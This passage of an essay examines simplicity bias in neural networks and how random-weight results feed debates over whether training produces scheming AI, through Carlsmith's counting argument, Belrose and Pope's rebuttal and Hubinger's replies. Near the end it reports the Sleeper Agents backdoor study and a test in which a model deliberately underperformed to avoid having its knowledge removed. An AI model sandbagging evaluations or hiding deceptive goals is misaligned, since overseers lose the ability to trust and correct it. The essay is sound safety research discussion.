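Other components also shifted the bias. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, pushed every design towards simple functions. Layer normalisation removed the dependence on weight scale, and multiplying internal signals together increased complexity. Teney and colleagues also built a network whose weights directly set the strength of each frequency in its output. With random weights, it produces functions that look like noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it is practically useless on new data. Chiang and colleagues' sampling result also did not hold for this design. Simplicity bias is therefore a property of particular designs, which researchers may have settled on because they work on real data.

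The differences persisted after training. In one task, networks had to classify whether a sum of integers fell in the lower half of a repeating cycle. ReLU networks could fit the training data for all three cycle lengths but generalised to new inputs only for the longest. Some networks with other activation functions generalised for all three after Teney and colleagues tuned the scale of the networks' internal signals, and the harder versions needed a larger scale. A bias towards simple functions therefore hurts generalisation when the target function is complex.

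The evidence is weaker for transformers, the design behind current language models. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with new random weights each time. The sequences were fairly compressible. Much as in simpler networks, ReLU lowered their complexity, while tanh and sine raised it. But the experiment measured the complexity of single output sequences, produced by always choosing the most likely next token, whereas P(f) concerns the whole map from inputs to outputs. A model could produce repetitive text and still respond to different prompts in a complicated way.

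### What "simple" means here

Truth-table entropy depends only on t, so it ignores the distances between inputs. A function that switches once between two large regions can have the same entropy as one whose output changes at random from input to input. Lempel-Ziv complexity depends on the order of the truth table, but that order is a poor guide to distance. The inputs 0111111 and 1000000 are in adjacent rows but differ in every bit, while 0000000 and 1000000 are 64 rows apart but differ in only one bit.

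This matters because most practical inputs, such as images and sounds, are close to continuous, and a useful notion of simplicity should reflect whether a small change to the input changes the output. Dividing a continuous space into cells gives a finite truth table, but the table doesn't record which cells are close together.

One defence is that different measures of complexity usually rank functions in much the same order, so a bias that appears under several of them is probably real. Experiments give this some support. Teney and colleagues found that their frequency-based measures, which do depend on distance, correlated closely with Lempel-Ziv complexity. The critical sample ratio also depends on distance, and in the 2021 study functions with a low ratio had higher probability and lower error on handwritten digits. However, even if measures agree when applied to the same object, a continuous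 function and its truth table may not rank alike. Teney and colleagues also found that different activation functions produced visibly different patterns, which none of their measures captured.

A separate difficulty is that some functions have very short descriptions but tiny probabilities. Parity is one example, and the identity function, which copies n input bits to n outputs, is another. In a fully connected network with independent, identically distributed weights in each layer, reordering a function's outputs does not change its probability. Copying the bits in order is therefore as likely as copying them in any particular scrambled order. For 100 bits there are about 10^158 orders, so the identity function has a probability of at most about 10^−158, even though it can be described in a few words and a typical scrambled order takes about 525 bits to specify.

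Training does not necessarily remove the bias. If the training data contain only odd numbers in binary, the last bit is always 1, so "always output 1" fits as well as "copy the last bit". The entropy bias favours the constant function.

Recognising palindromes is similarly difficult. A network has to compare the first bit with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Reordering the input bits leaves all probabilities unchanged, so this pairing is no more likely than any other. Only 16 of the 128 seven-bit strings are palindromes, which gives the function an entropy of 0.54 bits. A bias towards low entropy doesn't help either, because the constant 0 function has even lower entropy and is already right on 87.5% of inputs.

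Both examples have short descriptions because they repeat one rule at every position. A fully connected network has separate weights for each position, so every copy of the rule must be correct. Convolutional networks reuse weights across positions, which makes some repeated rules much easier to represent. The simplicity that P(f) favours therefore depends on the architecture. Madhow and Wang's theorem uses a measure of this kind, the size of the smallest network of the same type that can compute the function.

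### Entropy bias and lopsided data

Most of this evidence concerns simplicity in general, but in Appendix M of the 2019 paper, Mingard and colleagues tested whether entropy bias in particular affects learning. They took small samples of handwritten characters (100 images from a set with 10 classes and 500 from a set with 47) and labelled one class 0 and all the others 1. Before training, they shifted the threshold term of the output unit so that a random network would give more or fewer 1s on average. They then trained each network with SGD until it fitted the data.

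Shifts that made 1s more common before training generally gave higher test accuracy. For fully connected networks on the 10-class data, accuracy peaked when the average share of 1s in random networks was close to the true share. The other combinations of network and data showed no such clear peak.

High accuracy is easy to get here, because always answering 1 would score about 90% on the first data set and 98% on the second. Mingard and colleagues therefore also measured how many of the rare images each network identified when its cut-off was set to get 99% of the common ones right. This measure followed accuracy fairly closely in two of the experiments and was less regular in the others. For a fully connected tanh network, a positive shift improved both measures, so the gain there did not come only from guessing the common class more often. Mingard and colleagues call the results preliminary.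 Each point is an average of only ten training runs, and the shift changes SGD's starting point as well as the prior.

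## How the result is used in arguments about scheming

Joar Skalse and Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, also co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* that year with Evan Hubinger and others. *Risks from Learned Optimization* concerns trained models that search for whatever scores well on an internal objective, and it gave the idea of scheming its modern form. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training as a means to goals its developers did not intend. The paper also argues that a training method that prefers short descriptions may produce a model that searches, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules. The later dispute is about whether such a preference makes scheming likely, and the random-weights results have entered it mostly through secondary sources.

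### The counting argument

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) sets out a "strict" counting argument:

1. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward in training.
2. A schemer can get high reward with a very wide range of goals that extend beyond the current training episode, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue them.
3. So there are "more" schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
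4. Other things equal, SGD will therefore probably select a schemer.

The second premise holds because a schemer's good behaviour does not depend on what it ultimately wants. An AI that wanted to maximise the amount of hydrogen in the universe would do what its trainers asked if it expected this to preserve its goal and give it power later.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, because SGD might favour one kind of model. On this version, it seems that training could produce a schemer with high reward in many ways, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

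Carlsmith cites Mingard's work separately, when he asks whether SGD selects for simplicity. He refers to the 2020 preprint comparing SGD with random sampling and to a 2021 article by Mingard. He notes that if their findings hold, SGD is biased towards simplicity even before it starts optimising for reward. But he has not investigated them in depth, and he suspects that Levin's bound is close to vacuous. Any probability distribution can be used to assign short codes to its most likely outcomes, so likely functions may count as simple by construction.

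That suspicion is right about maps that take a long time to describe. But a network's map has a short description, so a function with a short code also has a short description in the ordinary sense. Carlsmith finds the sampling experiments with Lempel-Ziv complexity more substantive, and they are the better evidence.

### The overfitting parody

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked the inference itself in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) by constructing a parallel argument about overfitting. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, whereas a network that overfits can do almost anything on that data. By this reasoning, there are "more" overfitting networks, so SGD should select one.

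Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 10^8 possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions. About 10^430,096,561 of these fit all 992 training problems. Belrose and Pope report that the proportion of these with more than 50% accuracy on the remaining problems was too small for their software to compute. Calculated with logarithms, it is roughly one in 10^185,000,000, yet networks trained on this task do generalise.

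Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can express functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Goldstein's group rewarded networks for failing on held-out data, and obtained some that classified nearly all the training examples correctly but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. These networks were often close in weight space to one that ordinary SGD had found, which scored 98.5%.

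Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. They consider it invalid in general because the probabilities it gives depend on how the outcomes are divided up. The random-weights results suggest a narrower problem. Some functions occupy far more of weight space than others, so drawing weights at random makes those functions far more likely. Counting functions therefore gives the wrong probabilities even for an untrained network, and the error carries over to trained networks to the extent that SGD resembles random sampling.

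This supports the parody but weakens the general argument against the principle of indifference. A uniform distribution over weights, within some range, predicts a good deal of generalisation. It is also not an arbitrary assumption at initialisation, because programmers choose the distribution and a random number generator draws from it. Belrose and Pope mention, but do not accept, the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply indifference only to variables that explain the others. Under that proposal, weights would be a better candidate than functions or goals.

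Alex Turner, who read a draft of Belrose and Pope's post, said that both arguments rely on counting "the wrong things". He wrote that repairing the argument for scheming would require estimating how much of parameter space leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. He alluded to evidence that a function's volume in parameter space approximates the probability that SGD finds it. Belrose and Pope name neither Mingard nor Valle Pérez, and Carlsmith uses only the later work in his discussion of simplicity. None of them discusses the 2019 theorem.

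### Counting weights or programs

Hubinger replied that counting functions is never sound, and that his own arguments had always been about parameter settings or programs. He gave the example of a learner that sees points on a straight line. Many programs draw that line, he argued, because a short program leaves spare bits that can take any value. Someone might expect the learner to memorise the points instead, because a learner that memorises them can do anything elsewhere, but according to Hubinger this wrongly assumes that there is only one way to learn the line.

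Suppose every program has 1,000 bits. If specifying the line takes 100 of them, the other 900 can take any value, so 2^900 programs draw the line. If storing the points takes 600, only 2^400 programs memorise them, counting every variation in what they do elsewhere. So 2^500 times as many programs draw the line as memorise the points. A counting argument of this kind predicts generalisation, so the parody does not refute it.

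It is less clear whether Hubinger's earlier argument was of this kind. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he compares three types of well-behaved model to Christians. A Christ wants exactly what God wants, a Luther follows the Bible, and a Pascal behaves well out of fear of punishment and may care about anything. Hubinger counts one Christ, several Luthers and a huge number of Pascals. Turner objected that "only one" makes no sense for parameters, since many settings compute the same function, and Hubinger answered that the talk was a high-level presentation. But when an audience member at the talk asked what "model space" meant, Hubinger said that it could be either weight space or function space, and that the mapping between them was "pretty close" to one-to-one. The sampling experiments contradict that claim about the mapping, because some functions take up vastly more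 of weight space than others.

Belrose instead objected that Hubinger's example used the prior from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs all possible programs by length, whereas SGD adjusts the weights of a network whose size and structure are fixed. Hubinger replied that his criticism did not depend on that prior and that one should count "algorithms". Belrose doubted that the word had a clear meaning here. She suspected him of making three assumptions, all of which she rejected: that there is a fact about which algorithm a network implements, that such an algorithm resembles a Turing machine or a Boolean circuit, and that one can count algorithms separately from both networks and functions.

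Belrose suggested instead using the Gaussian-process approximation to wide networks, which Mingard and colleagues used to estimate P(f | D). Hubinger welcomed this as the sort of counting argument he liked, but said that such low-level priors are hard to connect to properties like deception. Belrose asked for such an argument and said she had never seen one. This gap is serious because the claim that more parameter settings correspond to schemers is empirical and could easily be false.

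One commenter sketched why training might be more likely to produce a long-range goal. A capable model has to make many long-range predictions, but needs only one internal quantity that closely tracks reward. If training turned one of these quantities into a goal more or less at random, it would be more likely to pick a long-range one. The commenter acknowledged that this assumes the network stores its goal in a separate place. Belrose and Pope reject that assumption. They think a network learns many context-dependent habits and that a "goal" is a description people apply to the resulting behaviour, so SGD would not be picking a goal at random from a set of candidates.

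### Does weighting leave anything to count?

In a later comment on the post, Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent. In terms of counting, the list of possible goals "aardvark", "abacus" and so on is much longer than the list containing only "helpfulness". In terms of simplicity, a program that sets the goal to whatever bits happen to come next is shorter than one that must specify "helpfulness". Byrnes claimed that the two descriptions give the same answer under any sensible prior over bit strings, and that neither implies that networks should fail to generalise.

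A reviewer of the post asked what counting adds once cases are weighted by simplicity. Counting works for lottery tickets because every ticket has the same chance. But if a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, one can be confident that its probability of heads is close to 0.6, even though nearly all possible values are further away. Another commenter replied that one can still count cases if one multiplies their number by their relative probability.

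That reply is correct, but anyone who makes it concedes most of the point. The probability of getting some schemer is the number of schemers times their average probability, so it can't be estimated from the number alone. In the perceptron theorem, the two factors cancel exactly. Similarly, a simplicity bias doesn't imply that training will produce the simplest goal, because a great many complicated goals could together be more likely.

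Byrnes also distinguished scheming from overfitting. A network that memorises must store more information for every training example. Storing 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits, even without recording which inputs they belong to, while a program for addition needs perhaps a few hundred. A schemer doesn't need to store more for each example, because it can work out the desired answer from its understanding of the training process. Successful generalisation is therefore stronger evidence against memorisers than against schemers.

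Belrose and Pope's second parody argues that overfitting is simpler than generalising because the network can compute a constant function outside the training set. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a very different function does not seem simple. The same figures support his reply, since specifying the exceptions to the constant function would alone take thousands of bits.

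Carlsmith defended the hazy argument with an analogy. Suppose Bob ate out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing his tastes, we should assign a substantial probability to Chinese. That probability should not change much if we learn that Bob went golfing last week, even though the town has far more cinemas than golf courses. Similarly, the success of deep learning counts against scheming only if it is evidence of a bias in training that also disfavours schemers. The obvious candidate is a bias towards simplicity, which again raises the question of whether schemers are simple.

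### Whether schemers are simple

According to one simplicity argument for scheming, SGD can select the simplest of the many goals that motivate scheming, whereas a non-schemer's goals are more constrained. Carlsmith thinks this simplicity advantage is probably real but tiny. A capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward anyway, so making one of them its goal only takes the extra parameters needed to point to it. If the model has 2^50 concepts, an efficient pointer takes 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, a typical non-scheming goal would need at most 50 more parameters than the simplest possible goal, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

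Whether that is negligible depends on why SGD favours simplicity. Carlsmith prefers the explanation that simpler algorithms free up parameters for other uses, in which case 50 parameters would hardly matter. But if SGD finds functions with probability roughly proportional to 2^−K, each extra bit halves the probability, and 50 bits change it by a factor of about 10^15. Carlsmith does not assume that SGD works this way. If it does, the same arithmetic applies to any extra parameters that scheming requires. He notes that reasoning about when to defect may take some, and a few dozen extra bits could cancel the whole advantage. Nobody has measured how many bits scheming saves or how many it adds, so a simplicity prior could favour schemers or non-schemers by a huge factor.

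Belrose and Pope think the known biases of networks are evidence against scheming. One of their reasons is that networks are biased towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Work on random networks, such as De Palma and colleagues' result on flipped bits, supports a bias of this general kind.

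The low-frequency bias is a reason to doubt that a random network would be a schemer, but it is only weak evidence about a capable trained one. The results are about how much the output changes relative to the raw input, while a trained network transforms its input into learned features, and a one-word difference can be large in those features. Language models routinely have to reverse an answer because of a single "not". The signs that a model has left training also need not be subtle, and might build up over a long task. The bias varies between architectures, and there is little evidence for transformers.

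*Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides some experimental evidence on whether training removes a switch of this kind. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, then gave them safety training. Hubinger reported that the deceptive reasoning survived in large models but not in small ones, and argued that this counts strongly against the idea that training naturally removes deception. Turner replied that the researchers had trained the behaviour in directly, and that training might act differently on deception that arose as a means to some other goal. The experiment shows that a large network can represent such a switch and keep it, but does not estimate how often SGD would find one without researchers training for it.

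### From weights to goals

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a random chord of a circle with an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks its endpoints uniformly, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre uniformly, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint uniformly. "At random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the sampling process. Likewise, the share of AI goals that are dangerous depends on how one describes the space of goals.

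The post's author still thinks that counting provides some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the less the space being counted resembles how developers train AI. One critic argued in the comments that friendly goals would be rare in almost any space. The author replied that only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes for animals as clever as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily.

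For an untrained network the sampling process is known, so P(f) is well defined and Bertrand's problem does not arise. It returns when we move from functions to goals, because nobody knows which regions of weight space contain schemers. The 2019 theorem does not help with this, because it describes how often tiny untrained networks output 1, which has no particular connection to whether a model schemes.

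No one has measured the parameter volume of schemers against that of non-schemers. The closest work is *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025), which starts from a trained network and estimates the volume of the surrounding region of weight space that gives similar behaviour. This region was smaller for networks that overfit than for networks that generalised, as one would expect if volume explains generalisation. In principle, the same method could compare a schemer with a non-schemer, but it measures only the region around one network, whereas a counting argument needs the total volume across all networks of each kind.

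### The 0.1% estimate and covert misbehaviour

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Their case against counting functions does not justify so low a number, because refuting an argument for scheming only removes a reason to expect it. A probability near zero requires positive evidence that training avoids scheming, and they offer only a brief list of reasons. Carlsmith also pointed out that they omitted arguments that depend on the path SGD takes. For instance, a model might pick up an unintended goal early in training and only later become capable of scheming for it. Turner's scepticism was narrower, covering only models that get ordinary pretraining and light further training. He excluded models that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents.

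Later models have misbehaved covertly without anyone training them to. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language models an arithmetic test and a document stating that models with very high scores would have their arithmetic knowledge removed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately underperformed, even when the prompt gave it no goal.

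This makes it hard to argue that hidden misbehaviour has to be trained in deliberately. It is still not a clear case of scheming, because the researchers supplied the incentive to do badly, and a model can respond to such an incentive without having behaved well in training to serve a long-term goal. The finding therefore bears on the 0.1% estimate only indirectly, by showing that one component of scheming can appear without anyone intending it.

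The experiment provides little evidence about inductive bias because the researchers tested models that had already been trained. The behaviour could have come from the training data, the rewards or a bias in the network. To isolate the prior's contribution, researchers would have to hold the data and rewards fixed, vary the architecture or the initial weights, and see how often the same behaviour appeared.
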